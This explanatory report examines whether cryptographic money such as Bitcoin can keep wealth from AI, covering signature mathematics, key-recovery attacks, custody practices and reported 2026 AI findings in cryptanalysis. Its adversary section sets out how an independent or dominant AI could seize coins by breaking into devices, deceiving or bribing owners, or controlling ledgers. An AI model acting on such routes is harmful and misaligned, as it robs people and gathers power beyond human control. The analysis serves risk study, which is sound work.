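# Can cryptographic money keep wealth out of an AI's reach?

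## How can a secret number hold wealth, and what would put it beyond an AI's reach?

Cryptographic money is money controlled by knowing a secret number. Bitcoin, the first kind to catch on, has run since 2009, when a programmer or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released it. No bank or government issues it. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared record, called the ledger or blockchain, which lists every bitcoin payment and so shows which coins can still be spent. Anyone can read the ledger, but moving a coin requires a digital signature, a number that proves the payer knows the right secret without revealing it.

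Some people hope that cryptographic money could hold wealth that a capable AI cannot easily take. Most other property depends on institutions and physical protection, but a bank can make a mistake or obey an order, and enough force will open a vault. A coin is protected by a secret number, and unless someone finds a shortcut, even a very intelligent attacker would need an impossibly long search to find it. An AI could instead attack the place where the number is stored, the person who uses it, the computers that must accept signatures made with it, or sellers' willingness to take the coin.

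### One payment, step by step

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob one bitcoin. She starts with a private key, *k*, a whole number between 1 and roughly 10⁷⁷. Her wallet (the program that manages her keys) picked it at random, as if by flipping a coin 256 times. Nobody issued or registered the number.

From the private key the wallet computes a public key, *K*. The calculation uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Starting from a fixed point *G* that everyone knows, the wallet adds *G* to itself *k* times:

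*K* = *kG*

A phone can calculate *K* from *k* in a fraction of a second, because there are fast ways to add a point to itself many times. Nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to go back from *K* to *k*. Whether an AI might find one is a mathematical question, and everything else in the scheme depends on the answer.

The wallet then turns the public key into an address, the label under which the ledger records coins. In the common older formats, the address is a hash of the public key (the output of a one-way scrambling function), so the key stays hidden until the owner first spends from that address. A newer format, in use since 2021, shows the public key from the start.

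The ledger records payments, not named accounts with balances. For example, it might show a payment of 1.2 bitcoin to Alice's address that hasn't yet been spent. To pay Bob, her wallet writes a message, *m*, that spends the whole sum. It sends 1 bitcoin to Bob's address and 0.1999 to a new address of Alice's as change, and leaves 0.0001 as a fee.

Next comes the signature. Bitcoin accepts two signature schemes, and the simpler one to follow, Schnorr's, works like this. The wallet picks a second secret number *r*, fresh for this payment, and computes *R* = *rG*. It hashes *R*, *K* and the message together to get a number *e*. Then it computes

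*s* = *r* + *ek*

(keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number, the count of points that *G* generates). The signature is the pair *R* and *s*. Anyone can check it, using public information alone, by testing whether

*sG* = *R* + *eK*

The two sides agree only if whoever made *s* knew *k*. An onlooker can't solve for *k*, because they have one equation with two unknowns, *r* and *k*. The message goes into *e*, so nobody can reuse the signature for a different payment. But if a careless wallet program uses the same *r* for two payments, an onlooker has two equations for the two unknowns and can work out the private key with simple algebra.

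Alice's wallet sends the signed message to a few computers on the network. Each one checks that the 1.2 bitcoin exists and is unspent, that the public key matches the address, and that the signature passes the test. If so, it forwards the message to others. The payment then waits in a pool with thousands more until a miner includes it in a block, which is a batch of payments. Miners compete to add the next block by searching by trial and error for a number that gives the block's hash a rare form. One succeeds about every ten minutes and collects the fees and some new coins.

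Each block contains the hash of the one before. To undo Alice's payment, a miner would have to redo the search for the block containing it and for every later block, fast enough to overtake everyone else. Developers usually treat a bitcoin payment as settled after six blocks, according to the Foresight Institute's *Improve Cooperation*, a chapter of a book on technologies for cooperation. Six blocks take about an hour. Alice also can't spend the same 1.2 bitcoin twice, because computers on the network reject whichever payment comes second in the agreed order.

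Nobody asked who Alice was. If a thief had copied *k*, the thief's signature would have passed the same test, and Bob's coin would have been just as good.

### What a bank does differently

In a bank transfer, the bank keeps the record, and Alice's password only lets her ask the bank to change it. The bank's staff and software can refuse or delay the payment, reverse it the next day, or freeze the account if a court orders it. Supporters of Bitcoin consider this the main thing wrong with banks. In *Opening statement*, a defence of Bitcoin, Bailey argues that Bitcoin differs from other digital money because it removes the trusted authorities who produce money, hold it for users or pass it along. As examples of what such authorities have done, Foresight Institute cites card companies cutting off payments to WikiLeaks and the US government using its influence over banks to shut out lawful businesses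 in Operation Choke Point.

The same power helps a customer whose money a thief has moved. A bank can cancel the transfer or make good the loss, but nobody has that job in Bitcoin. Which of the two is safer therefore depends on the threat. Veksler, in *How AI Will Steal Your Bitcoin Wallet*, expects advanced AI to be very good at theft and still prefers Bitcoin, because an attacker can compromise a central bank record at a single point, while copies of Bitcoin's ledger sit on computers everywhere. That is a fair point about the ledger, but it does much less for someone whose only copy of *k* is on a phone, because the phone is also a single point of attack.

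### Who keeps the key

In practice, owning bitcoin depends on how someone keeps *k*. With self-custody, the owner keeps it, often as a list of twelve or twenty-four ordinary words from which a wallet can regenerate the keys. Many people instead leave their coins with a custodian, a company such as an exchange that holds the keys and owes its customers the coins. Those customers are in the same position as bank depositors, usually with weaker guarantees. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) counted several hundred million dollars in losses from hacked bitcoin exchanges and traced them to the exchanges' own platforms rather than to a flaw in Bitcoin's protocol.

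A hot wallet keeps its keys on an internet-connected computer, or within reach of one, which makes payments convenient but also makes the keys easier to steal. Cold storage keeps the keys on a device or piece of paper that never goes online. To spend from it, the owner carries the unsigned payment to an offline device, signs it there, and carries only the signature back. An owner can also use threshold control, which splits the power to sign among several keys. If any two of three keys are required, for example, a thief who finds one can't spend the money.

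In two other arrangements, keeping a private key secret may not be enough to protect the money. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that holds coins and moves them by its own rules. Ethereum, a ledger built for such programs, has many of them. If the rules contain a mistake, an attacker can take the coins without learning anybody's private key. In 2016 attackers took about $60 million this way from a smart contract called The DAO, and Ethereum's users then adopted a changed version of the software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues call that rescue a terrible precedent, because the selling point of these systems had been that nobody could overrule the code. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The holder has a private key, as with bitcoin, but the issuer can usually freeze the token so that the key cannot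 move it.

### Where the idea came from

Timothy May was a founder of the cypherpunks, a group of activists who hoped to protect privacy by spreading cryptography. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, he predicted that people would soon do business over networks without ever learning each other's legal names. The political point, that neighbours cannot coerce a person they cannot identify, is plainer in his later essay *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*.

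Wei Dai, a young computer scientist, took that premise and designed money for it. In *b-money* (1998), he describes a community in which "the threat of violence is impotent because violence is impossible", since nobody can connect members to their true names or locations. Each member goes by a public key and keeps a list of how much money every key has. To pay, a member broadcasts a signed message, and everyone subtracts the sum from one key and adds it to another. New money goes to whoever solves a problem that takes a lot of computation. Dai thought this version impractical because it needs a broadcast channel that nobody can jam, so he added a second in which a smaller set of servers keep the accounts and post deposits that they forfeit if they cheat. He later told IEEE Spectrum (*Bitcoin*, 2012) that he had wanted to make possible purely voluntary online economies that could not be taxed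 or regulated by threat.

Much of this reappears in Bitcoin, which combined parts that had existed for years. Gwern's *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* dates public-key cryptography to 1980, cryptographic timestamps to 1991, and proof-of-work, the computationally intensive search that miners perform, to 1992 or 1993. Bitcoin kept the signatures from Dai's b-money but not the untraceable network, on which his argument against force depended. Bitcoin publishes every payment, and Foresight Institute warns that anyone can use statistical methods to link activity on a public ledger to people in the physical world, which invites kidnapping and torture for keys.

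The adversary in Dai's b-money text is a government, and the text does not mention AI. But Dai was also thinking about hostile superintelligence in those years, and he was wary of relying on cryptography against it. In a mailing-list message, Dai (1995) discussed Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which well-informed characters do not trust public-key cryptography. He found their distrust sensible. Someone who has no idea how much computing power the enemy has cannot rely on a code that is safe only because breaking it takes too much computing. Bitcoin's signatures are also safe only because forging them would take too much computing.

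Seventeen years later, Dai returned to the subject in a public exchange with Nick Szabo, another designer of early digital money. Szabo argued that if people could make software as secure as the best ciphers, an attacking program's intelligence and goals would not matter, which is close to the hope this report examines. He also argued that the security of property rights was one of the few real issues in the debate about AI. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), Dai replied that he had once thought much the same, and had begun writing a free cryptography library partly as a defence against something like the malevolent superintelligence in Vinge's novel.

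Dai gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that defenders were losing in every field of security except cryptography, and even dedicated security software kept turning out to have holes. The second, more fundamental reason was that an AI could talk an owner out of his own goals with a very convincing but wrong argument, even if his defenses were impregnable. It is unclear whether that owner would have kept his property. Dai concluded that nobody can say what "secure" means here without saying what the owner's goals are, and that this makes full security about as hard as building an AI that shares human values. Szabo replied briefly that computer security was still one of the two most important subjects and that law was the other. Another participant objected that law depends on the loyalty of the forces that enforce it, and that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong.

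The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies advanced technologies, has connected cryptographic property and AI most fully. Peterson and colleagues argue that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, meaning that a mathematical proof shows it does only what its designers specified, an attacker's intelligence makes no difference. They think Bitcoin and Ethereum are good places to develop such systems, because attackers there can steal real money and weak software fails early. Separately, they argue that once machines outdo people at all work, human skills will earn little, so people will need capital to live on.

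The paper proposes giving everyone alive a share in the unclaimed resources of outer space, which they would mostly receive in instalments. It does not advise buying bitcoin. Its security claim is also conditional. The proofs assume honest hardware, as the paper points out, and the fact that some systems have survived today's thieves does not show that they would withstand an AI.

The same three people developed these ideas into a book. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, summarises an updated version, in which cryptocurrency gives people "monetary sovereignty" and also serves as a test arena for secure software. The book suggests using a blockchain to record who owns what in space. But it does not rely on cryptography alone, and its last chapter, Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, combines commerce based on cryptography with a regime of property rights and a mechanism for physical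 enforcement. The chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, explains why physical enforcement is needed. Computer security is the main worry only as long as the intelligence has no "physical actuators", meaning machines with which to act on the world. If one entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger, the habit of voluntary dealing on which the scheme relies can also collapse.

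Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, saw a likeness between AI risk research and cryptoeconomics (the design of ledgers and their incentives), though he did not claim that coins were a refuge from AI. He argued in 2016 that both fields are trying to regulate a very smart system with a simple and inflexible one, and he urged their researchers to learn from each other. He wanted them to share techniques such as built-in delays and proofs that a program cannot take a certain action in less than seven days.

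A bolder argument sometimes made on internet forums about AI risk is that if the whole world did its business on blockchains, fees and decentralisation would limit what a hostile AI could gather, since limits on computation bind every mind. People who replied pointed out several flaws. A ledger like Bitcoin's also depends on no single party controlling most of the mining, and ownership of the mining machines can change. An AI could run on ordinary computers and ignore the blockchain. People would willingly trade with it if it had something to sell. Others noted that a program can hold cryptocurrency without an identity document, which no bank would allow, so the technology may help an AI more than it hinders one.

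The broadest claim comes from Balaji Srinivasan, in *All Property Becomes Cryptography*. He expects people to secure more than 99 per cent of everything valuable on blockchains, with exceptions such as the food on a plate. This conflates digital and physical property. A bitcoin exists only as an entry in the ledger, so whoever controls the entry has the coin. An entry can also list the owner of a house, but someone still has to evict anyone who moves in without the owner's permission.

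Veksler comes closest to recommending holding bitcoin through the arrival of advanced AI, but he too limits the recommendation. He expects the danger to be greatest just after the first human-level systems appear, when people use them to rob each other. He thinks a superintelligence acting for itself might not care about bitcoin, or might take what it wants by brute force.

### Seizure and withholding

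An adversary, such as an AI, seizes coins when it gains the power to spend them, by whatever route. Coins are withheld from an adversary that cannot spend them, whether or not the owner still can.

If Alice destroys the only copy of her key, and the mathematics holds, no intelligence will ever move those coins again. Alice can't move them either, so she is as poor as if a thief had taken them, even though the ledger still lists them at her address. The goal is to lock the adversary out while the owner can still pay. This is harder because an adversary can go after anything that lets Alice sign a payment, such as a device, her memory, or a friend with a second key. Measures that make a key harder to steal also tend to make it easier to lose, as when it is split into five pieces kept on five continents.

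An adversary may also be content to leave Alice with nothing, even if it gains nothing itself. This defeats the purpose of holding the money, though it is not seizure. Two of the five routes below work mainly this way.

| Route | What the adversary does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the key | Works out *k* from the public key, or guesses it because the wallet chose it badly | The coins |
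| Break into the computer | Copies the key, or gets the device to sign the wrong payment | The coins |
| Work on the person | Deceives, bribes or threatens someone who can sign | The coins |
| Control the ledger | Takes over most of the mining, or gets the network to change its rules | Power to block payments and reverse recent ones; other people's coins only if the rules change |
| Refuse the money | Declines to sell anything for it, or stops others from selling | No coins, but the owner's may buy nothing |

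Only the first route requires defeating the mathematics. The strength of the cipher, which is what makes people hopeful, doesn't protect against a gun or a forged video call from a relative.

### Three kinds of adversary

How much these routes matter depends on who is attacking, and "AI" covers at least three cases.

An AI-assisted thief is a person, gang or state that uses AI tools to steal. Such thieves want money for ordinary reasons, have limited budgets, fear arrest, and usually move on to easier victims. Their cheap options are breaking into computers and manipulating people. Almost none of them could take control of a large ledger, and they would have no reason to refuse the money, since they steal it to spend it.

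An independent AI pursues resources for itself, with expert skill but without command of physical force. It might run many copies that work on thousands of holders at once, for months, at little cost per victim. It cannot break down a door, but it can pay someone to do so if it has money, which makes its first successful thefts more serious than their size suggests. Foresight Institute considers computer security the main concern in roughly this case. A well-kept key also offers the most protection here, because cryptography resists the kinds of attack this AI is good at.

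A dominant AI outperforms people in every field and also commands physical force, supply chains or a state. Alice's key *k* may stay secret from it if she has hidden the key well and will not reveal it. But the AI can still find Alice, turn off the miners' electricity, or own everything she might want to buy. It may also have no use for her coins. Guive Assadi, however, argues in AXRP's podcast episode *48* (2026) that AIs with property rights of their own would be reluctant to undermine the security of property in general. If he is right, the AI's interest in a system of ownership would protect Alice's house as well as her bitcoin.

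## Could an AI work out the private keys by mathematics?

Alice's public key contains all the information anyone needs to find her private key. Only one *k* gives *K* = *kG*, so an attacker could in principle try every possible number until one fits. Finding *k* is known as the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The known methods for ordinary computers are far too slow, but nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible.

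### What the best public attack costs

Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, consists of the solutions to *y*² = *x*³ + 7, where the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime a little below 2²⁵⁶. The starting point *G* generates *n* different points, and *n* is also close to 2²⁵⁶.

Trying every *k* would take up to *n* steps. In 1978 the British mathematician John Pollard published a much quicker method. The attacker computes a long series of points, each of the form *aG* + *bK*, and keeps track of *a* and *b*. Each point determines how to compute the next one. Eventually the series returns to a point it has already visited, but with different values of *a* and *b*:

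*aG* + *bK* = *a*′*G* + *b*′*K*

Since *K* is *kG*, the attacker can now solve for the private key:

*k* = (*a* − *a*′) / (*b*′ − *b*)

(with the division done on remainders, as in the signature formula). The repeat comes surprisingly early for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. Among *n* points, the attacker can expect a repeat after about √*n* steps, which is 2¹²⁸ for Bitcoin's curve. A symmetry of the curve cuts the work by a factor of about two and a half, which hardly matters at this scale.

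The search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A very large AI data centre holds roughly a few hundred thousand good graphics cards, each doing a few billion steps a second, so it could do about 10¹⁵ steps a second. At that rate, the search would last about 10¹⁶ years, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. A thousand such data centres would still take about 10¹³ years. To recover the key in a week with one data centre, the attacker would need a method that takes only about 2⁶⁹ steps.

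| Steps the attack needs | Time at 10¹⁵ steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (Pollard's method) | 10¹⁶ years |
| 2¹¹⁰ | 40 billion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38 years |
| 2⁶⁹ | 1 week |
| 2⁶⁴ | 5 hours |

Alice's coins are in danger only if somebody finds a method about 2⁵⁹, or 600 million billion, times faster than Pollard's. A method a million times faster would be a major advance, but her coins would still be safe.

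Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any method which only adds points and compares them needs about √*n* steps. Even a superintelligence therefore couldn't do much better than Pollard's search unless it exploited something else about the curve, such as the coordinates of the points. Mathematicians have done this for some other curves. For instance, if the number of points on a curve equals the prime used for its arithmetic, an ordinary computer can find private keys almost at once. The designers of secp256k1 avoided the known weak types, but nobody has shown that there are no others.

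A method that worked on only a few public keys could also be used to break any other. Suppose it worked on one key in a million. An attacker could add a random multiple *rG* to Alice's public key, try the method on the result, and repeat with a new *r* until it worked. Subtracting *r* from the answer gives her private key. So a careful owner can't choose an especially strong key on this curve, provided that everyone picks at random. This is why investors fear a mathematical attack more than an ordinary theft. Thieves who rob an exchange get that exchange's coins, but a flaw in the cryptography could let them drain wallets across a whole network, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

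### P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis

People discussing AI and encryption often bring up P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Finding Alice's private key is a problem whose answers are quick to check, because anyone who guesses *k* can compute *kG* and compare it with her public key.

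If P equalled NP, a "quick" method of finding her key would exist, but it might be too slow to use. A method whose running time grew with the hundredth power of the key length would need 256¹⁰⁰, or 2⁸⁰⁰, steps for a 256-bit key, far more than Pollard's method needs. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) makes the general point that the importance of even a proof of P = NP to cryptography would depend on how efficiently the problems could then be solved.

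A proof that P and NP differ would not reassure Alice either. It would show that some problems in NP are hard, but nobody has proved that hers is one of them. Whether P equals NP is also a question about how the work grows as keys get longer. Alice's key has a fixed length, and the thief only has to cut the work at that length from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁹.

OpenAI has already used AI to disprove a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic puzzles take a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, researchers have since used that result to build slightly faster attacks on some newer kinds of encryption. The result gives no comparable help in finding Alice's private key. Writing that problem as a logic puzzle takes many millions of variables, so a slightly faster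 puzzle-solver is still much slower than Pollard's method.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread. People worried because much of cryptography uses primes. But number theorists had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and an attacker didn't need a proof to run any method that relied on it. The prime behind secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, is also public, so an attacker has no hidden prime to find. In the 1930s, Helmut Hasse proved a version of the hypothesis for elliptic curves of this kind. It gives a good estimate of how many points a curve has, but in ninety years nobody has turned it into a way of finding *k*.

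The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported that the research firm K33 likewise concluded that recent AI mathematics had not shown Bitcoin's cryptography to be compromised. But the proof did make a problem's age less reassuring, because the Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved since 1859. Cryptographers trust elliptic curves partly because people have studied them for this purpose since 1985 without improving on √*n* for well-chosen curves.

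### Quantum computers

In 1994, Peter Shor published a method that would find Alice's key quickly, but it needs a more powerful quantum computer than anyone has yet built. Quantum computers calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits.

Shor's method uses the same points *aG* + *bK* as Pollard's. If the attacker adds *k* to *a* and subtracts 1 from *b*, the point stays the same, because the added *kG* cancels the subtracted *K*. The points therefore repeat, and the spacing between repeats reveals *k*. An ordinary computer has to find a repeat by chance, but a quantum computer can prepare a state that covers all pairs *a* and *b* at once and make the parts of that state interfere, so that a measurement is likely to give information about the spacing. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key length, whereas the work in Pollard's method doubles with every two extra bits.

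Such a computer would need a large number of quantum bits and would have to correct their errors throughout a long calculation. Most researchers still think it is years away, according to Hindustan Times. The estimates of what it would take have been falling, though, and AI has begun to contribute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* cites a paper of 23 November 2026 in which AI-assisted optimisation made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA cheaper. (RSA is an older system, still common on the internet, that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bitcoin doesn't use it.)

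An AI might also find a method that does the quantum computer's work on an ordinary computer. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli claimed online that there was a proof of "P = BQP", which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problems that quantum computers can, including those Shor's method solves. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi treats the claim as trolling and reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it.

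### What AI has broken so far

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model not then available to the public, had found flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic designs. The flaws it had found earlier were mistakes in the programs that implement such designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two main attacks.

One was on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US agency that sets encryption standards. HAWK's keys depend on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that one kind of hidden symmetry in such a grid would allow an attack, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Claude found one, although one of the two copies of the model that looked at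 the idea dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work. The project took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher supervising it was not a specialist in lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version of HAWK. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. The Block reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

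The symmetry is peculiar to HAWK, so the attack does not work on Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, estimated on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. A single discovery that weakened secp256k1 as much would cut the work of recovering a key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which the data centre imagined above could do in five hours.

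Anthropic's other attack was on AES, the standard method for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Claude attacked a version with only seven, a common exercise among researchers. It made the best previous attack between 200 and 800 times faster, but the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Green considered this result a small advance on work from 2013 and much less interesting than the one on HAWK. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and nobody could run it to check the speed-up.

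Green's comments on why the attack on HAWK worked are more relevant to Bitcoin. The attack needed no new mathematics. Claude applied known tools more thoroughly than people had, which Green thinks is what AI does best. He is not very worried about ciphers such as AES, because their designers deliberately make them messy, leaving little structure to exploit. Public-key systems can't be messy in that way because they need a neat mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction and hard in the other. People have found only a handful of these, and Green lists the elliptic-curve problem among them. He says too few people have worked on these problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

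Bitcoin uses both kinds of cryptography. Its hash functions, which hide unused public keys and are used in mining, are messy designs, while Alice's signature depends on a neat one.

Green also argues that checking an AI's results now takes longer than producing them. Claude came up with its AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to convince themselves it was right. A similar delay would not protect Alice, because a proposed attack on her key is very easy to check. An AI could test its ideas on curves with short keys, where it already knows the answers. With a full-length key, it would only have to compute *kG* and check whether the result is *K*.

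AI has also made some progress on older public-key systems. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors in September to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). That shows skill in organising a very large calculation, but RSA keys in use today are much longer. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reviewed the public evidence on 28 November. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reports that the exchange found one mild AI-assisted improvement in factoring, which affects RSA and not blockchains, and no public demonstration of a practical attack on the signatures of any major ledger.

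Two days later Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One contains a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main new standards for exchanging keys and making signatures. The algorithm beats earlier ones only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said the algorithm had no practical effect, but that the company now had somewhat less long-term confidence in lattices with the extra structure that makes these standards efficient, as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers had raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without that structure.

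The Cryptography Incident Review Group had just formed to assess discoveries of this kind. Its 21 cryptographers included several people to whom Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November. The group agreed that there was no practical threat. IT-Administrator reported from the group's assessment that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would come nowhere near breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The group did expect somebody to improve the attack soon. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, also expected this but considered the gap between the theory and a usable attack very large, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

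Bitcoin's current signatures don't use lattices, so Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says* found nothing in the papers that would help anyone derive a private key or forge a signature. The papers matter to Alice only because lattices are one possible replacement for elliptic curves.

### The findings nobody has published

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the US government's classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its reason was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, amounted to "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* contrasts this with a calmer statement that the NSA issued the same day with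 the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the three agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The two texts are compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that they answer different questions. Little may be at risk today, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them when a better method arrives. The denial is also worded narrowly enough that it would still be true if the threat were immediate but confined to a few systems, or widespread but some years off. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

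In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter offered two possible explanations for the NSA's warning. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the NSA was reacting to Anthropic's lattice papers. A faster way to compute discrete logarithms could affect Bitcoin. A US official then said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in the papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

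On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. Both companies had reported them to the US government, which referred to the flaws in its announcement of 2 December.

The companies also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name any affected system, give a figure for how much easier an attack becomes, or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. They did not mention elliptic curves or Bitcoin, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

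The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography as the fix, and it mainly replaces RSA, elliptic curves and a few related systems, so the flaws are probably somewhere in that group. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs attention, according to The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026). He suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum". On 3 December, according to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve with keys as long as Bitcoin's.

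This is good reason to suspect elliptic curves, but it doesn't show that Bitcoin's curve is weak. P-256 and secp256k1 have different equations, and a flaw in one might not carry over to the other. Some flaws would also be impractical to exploit. An attack on secp256k1 that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would astonish cryptographers and justify replacing the curve, but the imagined data centre would need 40 billion years to carry it out.

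Judging by their plans, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to take the weaknesses more seriously than that. They had expected to spend several years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the critical systems done sooner.

### Is Bitcoin's curve among them?

Before any of this, on 7 October, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, told holders to "brace for the possibility" that AI would break the signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum, in the worst case within months. In *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, Stone (2026) contrasts this warning with the reply of Yehuda Lindell, Coinbase's head of cryptography, who saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened. Buterin advised people not to rush to move their funds.

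Drake warned about what could happen but produced no attack. Lindell's reply relied on the absence of public evidence, which was fair at the time. Since then, two laboratories have said they found real weaknesses in cryptography now in use, so his reply is less convincing than it was in October.

After the December warnings, Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, said the advisory did not show that anyone had broken 256-bit elliptic curves. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, agreed that it gave no evidence of a practical break and thought it justified a faster transition but not panic. Both comments, reported by The Block, describe the public record accurately, but neither man could know what the companies had kept back. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, had gone further in late November, a week before the laboratories' announcement.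 He predicted that no ordinary computer would ever break RSA or elliptic curves at the sizes people use, Freedom Bunker reported, but whether he is right depends on mathematics that nobody has done yet.

On present evidence, there is no reason to think anyone can compute a private key from a well-made public key today. It would be rash to count on that staying true for decades. The public evidence gives very little guidance about the years in between.

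### Who should know?

Buterin objected to the way the laboratories had handled their discoveries and wanted them to publish in the ordinary scientific way. He said selective briefings were turning cryptography into "a toxic social game" in which people try to work their way up "the leak chain" (The Block). Anyone who learned early of a flaw in Bitcoin's signatures could also gain from it without stealing any coins, by selling before everybody else.

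OpenAI and Anthropic justify looking for weaknesses by arguing that finding them early gives defenders time to act. They cite Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models, and are adding safeguards meant to stop those models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

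Goldwasser's argument supports doing the research, but it also implies a limit to what secrecy can achieve. If adversaries will find the flaws anyway, keeping the methods private only delays them, and the length of the delay depends on the adversary. A thief using a public AI model may have to wait for somebody to publish or leak the method. An independent AI as capable as the unreleased models could rediscover it for itself. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises another danger, that thieves might steal the method from the laboratories.

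Publishing everything at once would also be risky if the flaw does affect Bitcoin, because its users would need a long time to agree on new signatures and move their coins. The laboratories could instead name the affected systems without giving the method, though even that would show rivals where to look. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, a member of the review group, had called in November for the laboratories to give academic cryptographers access to their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block. Reports of failed attacks would be very useful to holders. If an unreleased model had spent months on secp256k1 and got nowhere, that would be better evidence that the curve is secure than any reassurance.

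### Keys that an attacker can guess

A strong curve does not protect a private key that is easy to guess. An incident during the November rumours illustrates this. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano ledger, said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, and on 29 November he posted a hash of its title. According to thezvi, somebody had worked out the title by the next morning. They presumably hashed likely titles until one matched, which does not require breaking the hash function.

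Private keys can fail in the same way. The twelve words from which many wallets regenerate their keys encode 128 random bits, and twenty-four words encode 256. If the bits are random, intelligence doesn't help in guessing them, because there is no pattern to learn. Altcoinlog's *Взлом криптографии ИИ* (2026) makes this point and describes a failure of randomness in COLDCARD, a device for keeping bitcoin keys offline. An error in the device's built-in software meant that some of the word lists it produced had only about 40 bits of strength on older models and about 72 on newer ones. Thieves could search for the keys on their own computers without touching the devices. At a million guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about thirteen days for 40 bits and 150 million years for 72.

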